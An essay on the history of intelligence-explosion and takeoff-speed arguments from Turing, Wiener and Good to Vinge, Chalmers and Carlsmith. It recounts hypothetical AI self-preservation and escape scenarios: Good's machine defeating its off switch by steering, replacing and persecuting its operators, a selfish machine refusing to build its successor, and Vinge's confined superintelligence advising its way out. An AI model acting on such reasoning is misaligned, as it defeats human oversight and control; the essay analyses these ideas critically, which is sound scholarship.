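# Takeoff speed and the intelligence explosion in the origins of the AI control problem

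## The argument in brief and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence grows rapidly because each generation of machines helps build a better one. The British mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good put forward early versions of the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. If an explosion ran its course, it would end in superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Later writers on artificial intelligence (AI) connected the idea to the control problem, which is how to ensure that a system more intelligent than its makers does what they intend. Much of the argument about that problem concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and how long it would last.

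### The argument in five steps

1. Machines can reach the human level in intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
3. So machines that surpass people in intellectual work can design better machines than people can.
4. So growth in machine intelligence may feed on itself, as each generation designs a better successor.
5. So people may lose control of the machines, unless the machines want what people want.

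In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the first four steps an unusually careful form. He distinguished AI (at least as intelligent as an average human) from AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++ (as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). He argued that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. "Before long" can mean centuries, and "soon after" can mean decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention, so a nuclear war or a successful ban on research would stop the process without refuting the argument.

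The central step in the argument is from AI+ to AI++. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one better than any that people could have designed. Since people designed the first machine, the second is better than the first. The same reasoning then applies to the second machine. It does not apply to a machine that only equals its designers, so for the step from AI to AI+ Chalmers relies on the steady improvement of computer technology.

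Chalmers offers the human brain as evidence that machines can reach human-level intelligence. If the brain is a machine, and people eventually learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will count as AI. Some philosophers object that such a simulation would not really understand anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That seems fair here, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

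The word "may" in the fourth step is important because a series of machines, each better than the last, can still level off if every gain is half the size of the one before. The loop in which AI improves AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, whether one program changes itself or many systems build a successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term whether capabilities explode, progress only speeds up by some multiple, or the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense, the loop already exists. Ord's examples include AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and AI that helps write the code of new AI systems. But a working loop is weak evidence of an explosion. A survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), cautions that even proven gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

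### What the fifth step needs

Chalmers concludes only that AI++ will exist. He treats whether that would be good or bad as a separate question, which depends on how intelligence relates to value. A machine could be a better engineer than any living person and have no aims of its own, or it could share its makers' aims. An argument that great ability leads to a loss of control needs further claims about what the machines pursue and what people do with them.

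Writers often fill the gap with an analogy. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds this kind of comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces advanced AI. The analogy gives a reason for caution, but it doesn't supply the missing premises.

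One of those premises is that the machines are agents, meaning systems that choose actions in the world to bring about some goal. A tool or oracle instead supplies answers or plans and leaves the acting to people. The first four steps do not mention goals, and a machine could in principle design its successor simply because an engineer asked it to.

Another premise is that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, give the example of a very intelligent system with the aim of making paperclips, which would use its intelligence to make them and would not conclude that the aim was silly. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses, a general one when it predicts superintelligence and a merely instrumental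 one (skill at reaching given ends) when it claims that intelligence can serve any goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the instrumental sense is enough for both claims. If he is right, the argument survives the objection, since skill at reaching ends also makes a rival hard to stop.

Even so, orthogonality establishes only that bad goals are possible. Someone who expects a loss of control must also think that such goals are likely and that the systems would act on them in ways people could not reverse. Carlsmith's report sets out the premises this requires. By 2070, he supposes, it becomes feasible to build systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works, and people have strong incentives to build them. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power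 in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Some of the deployed systems then seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Together they permanently disempower humanity, and this amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability of all of this happening at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. He calls the estimate highly unstable, and the list of premises is probably more useful than the figure.

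Those premises do not include an intelligence explosion, and Carlsmith says he does not regard a sudden or concentrated takeoff as essential to the worry. People might therefore lose control of machines that improved slowly, or an explosion might produce machines that do as their makers intend. Speed matters to the control problem mainly because it affects how much time people have to find and fix mistakes.

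### Four questions about takeoff

Disputes about "fast" and "slow" takeoff are confusing partly because the words cover several questions. Matthew Barnett, who collected the definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), reports that when pressed, people on either side often turn out to mean something he had not expected.

Writers measure the length of takeoff in different ways. Bostrom counts the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would bring faster growth than any in history. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), starts counting when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and stops when it could do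 all of them. Davidson's period ends about where Bostrom's begins, so a "three-year takeoff" on one measure doesn't correspond to any fixed length on the other.

A separate question is whether progress jumps. Barnett takes his definition of a discontinuity from the researcher Katja Grace, who defines it as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would have led people to expect. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) illustrates the difference with weapons. Guns improved through many small inventions, and early ones were in some ways worse than crossbows. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly, because a chain reaction does not occur at all until several breakthroughs are in place together. Recursive self-improvement does not by itself imply a jump in AI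 progress. Before any system can speed up AI research enormously, weaker systems will probably speed it up a little, so progress can accelerate without a jump. A jump requires some threshold below which self-improvement fizzles out and above which it sustains itself.

Progress can therefore be smooth and very quick. Davidson put the probability of a takeoff of under a year at about 15%, even if progress is continuous. The blog post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggests that smooth takeoff might on average arrive sooner, because AI would start helping with AI research earlier. This is a guess about averages, but it is reason enough not to use "slow" to mean "smooth".

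One project might pull so far ahead that it could dominate the world, a lead Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, or many might advance together with none far in front. Which happens may depend on what the feedback loop includes. The research group Forethought, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expects an explosion in software alone to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. It expects one that also needed better chips, or the whole industrial base, to spread power more widely.

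The remaining question is whether the systems are agents. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that AI tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process exceeded human ability without containing an agent. Everitt and colleagues report the standard reply, that people will want systems that act for them and competitors will supply such systems. They add that a collection of tools might come to behave like an agent. Reaching human level does not settle the question, because a system could do most economically valuable work without pursuing goals of its own, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

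A hypothetical case shows that these questions are independent. Five companies reach human-level AI in the same January, and all five have superintelligence by the end of June. Each month's progress matches a curve that forecasters drew the year before, and no company is ever more than two weeks ahead. The systems propose experiments and designs, and staff decide which ones to carry out. Takeoff lasts only six months, but progress is continuous, no company dominates and none of the systems is an agent. Any of these features could change alone. If four of the companies had gone bankrupt in January, a single project would have followed the same smooth curve. If the fifth had let its systems hire contractors and run laboratories in pursuit of some goal, those systems would have been agents. And if takeoff had lasted thirty years, with one overnight leap in the middle, it would have been slow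 but discontinuous.

These questions are logically independent, but in practice one answer may make another more likely. Faster progress, for example, makes a lead of a given length more valuable. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a scenario in which the leading companies stop sharing their results while AI accelerates their research, until a six-month lead is worth as much as a lead of 15 to 150 years would have been during the Industrial Revolution. Progress in that scenario is continuous, but one project may still become able to take over the world.

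### Dates and visible change

Takeoff speed is also distinct from the date at which AI reaches human level. In 2010 Chalmers combined a distant date with a short takeoff. He said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but that a step from AI+ to AI++ within years was not an unreasonable guess. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suspects, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, that many people who worry little about AI expect the opposite, with human-level systems arriving within a few years and then a very long wait before those systems transform the real world.

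Cotra's wording raises a further distinction, between how fast the machines improve and how fast society visibly changes. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that takeoff speed refers only to the machines' level of intelligence. He thought the word "explosion" misleads people into picturing social upheaval. He also argued that a takeoff lasting hours or days could disrupt society less than one lasting years, because more intelligent systems would act with more care and skill. That conclusion assumes that the systems already have the right goals, which the control problem puts in doubt, but the distinction between machine improvement and social change doesn't depend on that assumption.

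Davidson draws the same line between "capabilities takeoff" and "impact takeoff". He guessed that AI might take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, and about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, provided that its goals matched human intentions. Regulation, habit and caution account for the lag. If the goals did not match, he expected the order to reverse, since systems that seized power would act without human permission. Cotra nevertheless prefers to measure takeoff by its effects, especially progress in physical technology, because "human-level" and "superintelligent" are such imprecise terms. But her measure would show little while an explosion was still confined to software in a few companies' data centres, which is when outsiders would most want to know about it.

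There are three broad positions on the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed the case for a fast takeoff by a single system. Robin Hanson, Christiano and Davidson expect AI to transform the economy through many projects and many intermediate systems, though not necessarily slowly. Others doubt that any explosion will occur, because they expect diminishing returns or persistent bottlenecks in hardware and data. The three groups disagree about whether AI research can speed itself up enough to cause an explosion, whether the resulting systems will be agents or tools, and whether people will have time to correct their mistakes.

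## Turing, Wiener and Good, 1948 to 1970

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler warned that people were creating machines that would succeed them, and he urged people to destroy every machine. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea from Butler through many scientists and novelists, each of whom added a little. Between 1948 and 1970 a few scientists tried to explain how machines could exceed people, or escape their control, without anyone intending it.

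### Machines that build and machines that learn

In a 1948 text that Muehlhauser quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed that an automaton above a certain level of complexity can build a copy of itself or something more complicated. Below that level, he thought, a machine is normally more complicated than what it makes, so a line of machines building machines would get simpler with each generation. In 1949 he added that above a "critical size" the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself.

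This is close to an intelligence explosion, but von Neumann was describing construction, not thought. A more complicated machine isn't necessarily a better designer, and he said only that explosive growth could happen "if properly arranged". He reportedly also spoke of an approaching "singularity", though Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thinks he meant ordinary technological progress.

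In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester, Turing (1951) reached a more alarming conclusion by a different argument. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. The machines would learn from experience, would not die, and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so they could outstrip people without designing better machines.

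So Turing's argument does not depend on machines improving their own design, the step that later writers treat as central. Machines that keep and pool what they learn might overtake people even if their design never improved. But this mechanism gives no particular reason to expect growth to feed on itself. Machines of a fixed design might learn quickly at first and then level off, and Turing did not estimate how far they would surpass people or how long it would take. Muehlhauser seems right to list the lecture as an early statement that machines might take over quickly, and to date the idea of an intelligence explosion itself to 1959.

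*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another 1951 talk, in which Turing briefly raised the possibility that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He didn't examine whether this would work. His point was that even if it did, people would feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

### Wiener's control problem

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), arrived at the control problem without assuming an intelligence explosion. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he expected that the brain would remain better than the machine at some level for a long time. He thought machines could be dangerous anyway, because they already acted much faster than people within a limited task. People may be able to understand any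 machine they build, but they may not do so until long after it has finished its task.

Wiener's main example was an IBM program for playing checkers (draughts). It reviewed past games to adjust the weight it gave to different features of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such programs had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". For checkers that is an exaggeration, since the programmer could still switch the computer off and had lost only the ability to foresee what the program would do.

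That loss is more serious in war, and Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch missiles. Their makers would have to train them on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war that the country did not survive.

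Wiener also explained that the ability to switch a machine off might not be enough to prevent a disaster, because the operator needs to know that the disaster is coming. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he gets no information about where his limbs are. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine in this example is dangerous because it does harm before its owner notices, which doesn't require superhuman speed.

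Wiener's best-known conclusion applies to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in. He wrote that people using such machines had better make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. If the owner can instead notice a mistake and reverse it, a roughly stated purpose may be good enough.

Wiener was less careful when he compared intelligent machines to slaves. He argued that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a Greek philosopher enslaved by a duller Roman and quietly running the household. But the philosopher had wishes of his own before he was enslaved. A large part of the current dispute is about whether a machine would have any, so Wiener assumed much of what he needed to show.

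### Good's first versions

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. The two men discussed intelligent machines there, according to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a Gizmodo excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. Good published the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1959, but historians usually credit the idea to his 1965 paper, as *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) does. The 1965 paper itself refers readers back to a book review he wrote in 1951.

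Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) is the written version of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. Most of it concerns the perceptron, an early artificial neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, and only a few lines on the last page discuss the explosion. Good argued that once people had designed a machine that was "good enough", perhaps at a cost of $100 million, they could put it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly" occur, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but he didn't say how to do it.

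Good did, however, give a reason to expect the change to be sudden. He guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, the transition from a world without any very good machines to one with a large number of excellent ones would be "very short". His critical size is a threshold of usefulness, whereas von Neumann's concerns what an automaton can build. To lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt, Good proposed more work on the rival approach of programming ordinary computers to imitate intelligent behaviour. Programs for checkers and for proving theorems had already had limited success.

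This must be one of the earliest proposals for slowing a takeoff. Unusually, Good wanted people to work harder on a technology that would produce useful results along the way, rather than hold back the brain-like machines.

The next version, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 1962 in the collection *The Scientist Speculates* and describes a route to the explosion. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. Good therefore reasoned that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but "a further small percentage increase" would be enough to match the baby Newton and go beyond. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a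 larger and far more economical one.

The evolutionary argument is suggestive, but the time evolution spent on a step may be a poor guide to how hard the step is for engineers. Good himself had called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" in the 1959 report. The last step may have taken evolution little time because the groundwork already existed, and engineers who matched the lizard by other means might lack that groundwork.

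At this stage, he wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". According to a note, by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred in any science. Medicine, for example, would make giant strides every month. This definition measures scientific results, whereas later definitions of takeoff mostly measure the machines' abilities or economic growth. In principle, a single machine that never improved itself could produce such an explosion.

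Good also noticed that the explosion could stall if the machine were selfish, because it might refuse to design a much better machine that would replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger, and in 1965 he added that it could gradually change "out of all recognition". This keeps the explosion going, but it is odd as a safety measure because it gives more power to a machine already suspected of selfishness and removes one of the few reasons it might have to hold back.

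Good thought that machines could communicate much faster than a human committee, perhaps so closely that whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He thought the world should eventually have only one of these "futuristic oracles", and that the United Nations should control it, because separate machines might come into conflict. Even if America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference by satellite and would presumably decide to join together. Good called this a possible route to world government.

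Good's joke obscures a gap in his argument. Machines that negotiate a merger between two superpowers are doing much more than answering questions, and Good didn't explain why the merged machine would remain under the United Nations' control. Later writers have developed the idea of an oracle more carefully.

### The 1965 argument and its proviso

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design machines better than itself. The result, he wrote, would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make,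 provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Barrat complains that writers almost always leave out the proviso. He overstates this, since Burden and his co-authors quote it in full, but leaving it out does make Good's sentence read as a simple promise. Good was saying that the benefits depend on control, and that people might have to learn from the machine itself how to control it. He thought it curious that so few people outside science fiction made this point.

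The proviso is somewhat circular, because if people can't tell whether a machine is docile, they can't tell whether its advice about control is honest. Perhaps Good meant that the first machine might be safe enough to consult for a while, and that people could use its advice to manage later and more capable ones. That plan is coherent, but nearly everything in it depends on the first machine. Good was still attracted to a similar idea in 1982, when he wrote that one approach to designing an ethical machine would be to build an ultraintelligent one and then ask it to solve the problems of philosophy.

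Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being, so takeoff in Bostrom's sense is over before Good's 1965 explosion begins. Good argued that machines would then pull even further ahead. In 1962 he had started from a machine at about Newton's level, and in 1959 from one that was merely "good enough".

In his 1965 paper, Good guessed how much more an ultraintelligent machine would cost than a human-level one. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. He gave no evidence for this figure. If he was right,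 the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is narrow, and money could close it quickly.

### What he assumed about speed and agency

The main weakness of Good's argument is that it doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". He shows, at most, that each machine could design a better one. He doesn't show that the improvements would stay large or come faster and faster, so the series might still level off.

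In his 1962 essay, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people would have to be satisfied with machines for retrieving information, translating and composing rather uninspired music. He also noted that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, much as a company or a country can grow too large. He thought it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist, but he gave no argument for those odds. An editor's comment at the end of the essay adds that some scientific problems might resist even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time, and that human scientists might get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The comment's main example, psychical research, is unconvincing today, but the general point that even a very intelligent machine may have to wait for evidence doesn't depend on it.

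Good also weakened his own argument for a sudden change. In 1959 he expected machines below the critical size to be nearly useless, but by 1962 he thought that even machines with only "a modicum of intelligence" and an immense memory would "almost certainly transform" scientific research and trade. In 1965 he expected that, until ultraintelligence arrived, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in very close partnership, and that by about 1980 the results would attract large grants. These passages suggest a gradual build-up in which each stage helps to fund the next. Such a build-up makes a very short transition less likely, though it would not prevent an explosion.

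Good's dates were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or roughly 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. These errors are a reason to distrust his sense of the difficulty, including his guess that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as ordinary intelligence, but they do not refute the claim that an explosion would follow once a suitable machine existed.

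Good was never consistent about agency. He sometimes described the machine as an instrument to which people give aims or put questions, and at other times as selfish or as a participant in summit conferences. When he considered the objection that machines can't have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, he replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. This is a reasonable answer, since a missile is dangerous whether or not it feels anything, but a person chose the missile's target. Good did not explain how a machine built to serve people would come to have some other aim, or why a machine that only designs other machines would need aims at all.

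### Why switching off the power might fail

*Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) is the closest Good came to an account of how people would lose control. He predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and called for an association to deal with the dangers. He wrote that even a small chance of the machine arriving soon justified thinking about it, and he hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

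Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good replied, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, that the machine could recommend who should operate it. It could recommend paying them well and choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", just as they should with politicians.

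In the early part of this story, the machine only gives advice, and people follow it because each recommendation looks reasonable. Wiener worried about a different problem, in which operators have the switch but don't know when to use it. Good's operators might know when to use it but not want to, or they might no longer be there. The machine also wouldn't need to move quickly, since it could take decades.

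Muehlhauser also records that a writer named Cade described a similar pressure in 1966. He argued that a government that restricted what its machine could know would get worse decisions from it, while one that lifted the restrictions would in effect hand over the country. Cade expected governments to hand over control anyway, because otherwise a rival that had done so would dominate them. His argument explains why people might accept the machine's advice even if they foresaw that they would lose control.

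Good's own story shows that a machine that wanted to stay switched on could probably defeat a simple off switch, which is a useful answer to anyone who thinks the switch is a sufficient safeguard. The story does not explain why the machine would want to stay on, or give any reason to think that machines generally would.

### Survival or extinction

Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The claim is puzzling because Good had already written that such machines might exterminate the human race, and he never defended it at length. He said that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that although it would create social problems, it might solve them along with those "created by microbes and men". The microbes presumably stand for disease, and Barrat suggests that the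 problems created by men were the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. Good's other writing gives this some support, since he described a route to world government in 1962 and proposed a computerised scheme for "press-button peace" in 1970.

If people are likely to destroy themselves without help, each year of delay adds to the risk, which may be why Good wanted the machine early. But the argument requires comparing the danger of waiting with the danger of the machine, and he did not do this.

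Good suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the value of John Maynard Keynes's life to the world, which an economist had put at £100,000 million or more. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. On these figures, £100 million would be a fair price for a one-in-a-billion chance of success. But Good admitted that the machine's value might be negative, because the human race might become redundant. If success were as likely to lose the world a megakeynes as to gain it one, the expected value would be zero, and the calculation would give no reason to spend anything.

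He did not regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. In 1970 he imagined a society of machines that outlived humanity. If the machines could not be conscious, it would be a "zombie world" with a value of zero. He thought this was better than many human societies, whose value he considered negative because most people in them had lived in misery.

Late in life Good seems to have changed his mind about survival, judging by a biographical note he wrote in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat obtained a copy after Good's death from his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good quotes his opening sentence and, referring to himself in the third person, says he "now suspects" that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He also says that people are lemmings and that international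 competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

Barrat is not always reliable on the history. He dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to talks that Good gave in 1962, although it already appears in the 1959 report. But he quotes the note, and there is no obvious reason to doubt the wording. In 2005 Virginia Tech, where Good had been a professor, reissued the opening of his 1965 paper with the original sentence unchanged. This is only weak evidence that Good had changed his mind again, since old papers are often reprinted without changes.

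The report that Good reversed his view is probably correct, but the reversal is narrower than it may sound. The note says that Good "suspects", and Barrat quotes nothing in it that withdraws the claim that an explosion would occur. Good had also considered the possibility of extinction before. His view of international rivalry had changed most. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to settle it by joining together, but by 1998 he thought it was the reason nobody would be able to stop the machines.

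## Vinge and the singularity, 1983 to 2005

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam, a mathematician and friend of von Neumann, recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam does not mention intelligent machines in the passage, and his sentence does not make clear which of them chose the word.

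In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Near an "essential" singularity, in the technical sense, the function does not approach any single value, even infinity. If Ulam meant the word in that sense, it would suit a claim about unpredictability better than one about infinite growth.

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, tied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first used it this way in 1982, on a panel at a conference of AI researchers. In January 1983 he published a column in the magazine *Omni* that he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the column's main passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge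 wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole.

Vinge was partly describing a problem he faced as a novelist. He wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, so that the world stayed simple enough to describe. In 2001 he explained how his idea differed from von Neumann's. Both men expected technology to make the future unknowable, but Vinge thought it would do so by creating something smarter than people, so only his version leads to a control problem.

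The idea spread first among science fiction readers. The dictionary cites a 1989 story in which characters learn what the term means, and a 1994 piece that describes believers as victims of an illness who think microelectronics is a "doomed" industry. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, Vinge said that machines smarter than any human would end the human era.

### The 1993 paper

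Vinge set out his full argument in March 1993 at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build superhumanly intelligent computers. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Good had considered only machines, but Vinge thought enhancing people was very likely easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Since then AI has advanced much faster than any of the alternatives.

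Vinge said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The end of his range is still about four years away, so his forecast has lasted better than Good's.

The forecast rested mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge expected the software to take longer, with many false starts. Nobody knew how much computing the brain does. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another minority thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, computers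 would close the smaller gap in about 15 years, around 2007, and the larger one in about 50, around 2042.

Vinge also wrote that if the singularity failed to occur, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Clock speeds did stall in the middle of that decade, but designers used more processors in parallel, and the computing power available for AI kept growing.

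Vinge expected the change itself to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He thought it might surprise even the researchers who caused it, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, and cited a story by Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. He didn't calculate any of these periods, but argued by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that did this even faster would bring a similar acceleration. The analogy makes a large speed-up plausible, but gives no reason to expect days instead of decades. Humans took many thousands of years to turn their advantage over other animals into an industrial economy.

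Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a mind like a human one that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, though he admitted it was hard to say what that would be like. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, which would probably not produce a single human insight even after a thousand years of thinking like a dog.

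The distinction weakens his case for a quick runaway. Faster hardware could turn a human-level machine into a weakly superhuman one almost at once, but his dog example shows that speed alone may never lead to strong superhumanity. Something also has to discover how to build a better mind. Fast human-level minds might discover this, since people, unlike dogs, study how minds work, but Vinge did not show that they would discover it quickly.

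### Competition and the futility of a ban

Vinge thought the singularity would happen if it was possible. He argued that even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage. A country that outlawed the work would only ensure that somebody else succeeded first.

This argument is weak when applied to the last step. Governments that really feared superhuman machines would not see building the first one as a prize, and each would have a reason to support a ban that also bound its rivals. Vinge did not discuss treaties or inspections. His argument works better for the many earlier steps, because each is useful and looks fairly harmless, and no government can be sure which will turn out to be the dangerous one.

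Vinge thought people still had some influence over the singularity. He compared them to someone about to start an avalanche, who can choose where to give the first push but may not know which push is best.

### The dispute with Drexler over confinement

Good had hoped that a docile machine would tell people how to control it. Eric Drexler made a more cautious proposal in *Engines of Creation* (1986). As Vinge reports it, Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming soon and that they threatened humanity's position. But he thought people could keep such machines behind physical barriers or bind them with rules, then examine the machines' results and use them safely.

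Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to the outside, held by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would also set him free. At that ratio, the prisoner would have about 114 years to plan his next message while the jailers spent an hour discussing his last one.

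The thought experiment assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. Any human reader would, but Vinge gives no reason why a machine built to answer questions would want to. It also assumes that more time to think would give the prisoner the knowledge he needs. He may need to learn who the jailers are and what they fear, and he can learn this only as fast as they send him information. Finally, the jailers have to act on his advice. They are under no pressure to hurry, so they could spend a year checking it or ask only for answers that are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs.

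These objections don't fully rescue Drexler's plan, because people would want superhuman machines mainly for work they could not do themselves. A proof is easy to check, but a new drug or an unfamiliar machine may contain a flaw that no human examiner would recognise, so examination protects people less as their requests become more useful. Vinge's prisoner is also only weakly superhuman, and a better mind would presumably be better at persuading its jailers. Vinge showed that confinement becomes harder as people ask for more, but not that it can't work.

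Vinge had a separate argument against building rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's stories about robots. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them. On this argument, safe machines might be possible, but the people who built them would lose to competitors who preferred the more dangerous version.

Vinge gave no evidence that safety reduces a machine's ability so much. A rule against deceiving the owner, for example, might make little difference to most tasks, and many buyers would pay for it. The argument about competition also depends on who suffers when a machine gets out of control. A company that expected to bear the damage would have a reason to accept a slower product, but an army losing a war might not. This argument still seems stronger than the one about the prisoner, because it works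 even if only a few competitors take the risk, as long as nobody can stop them.

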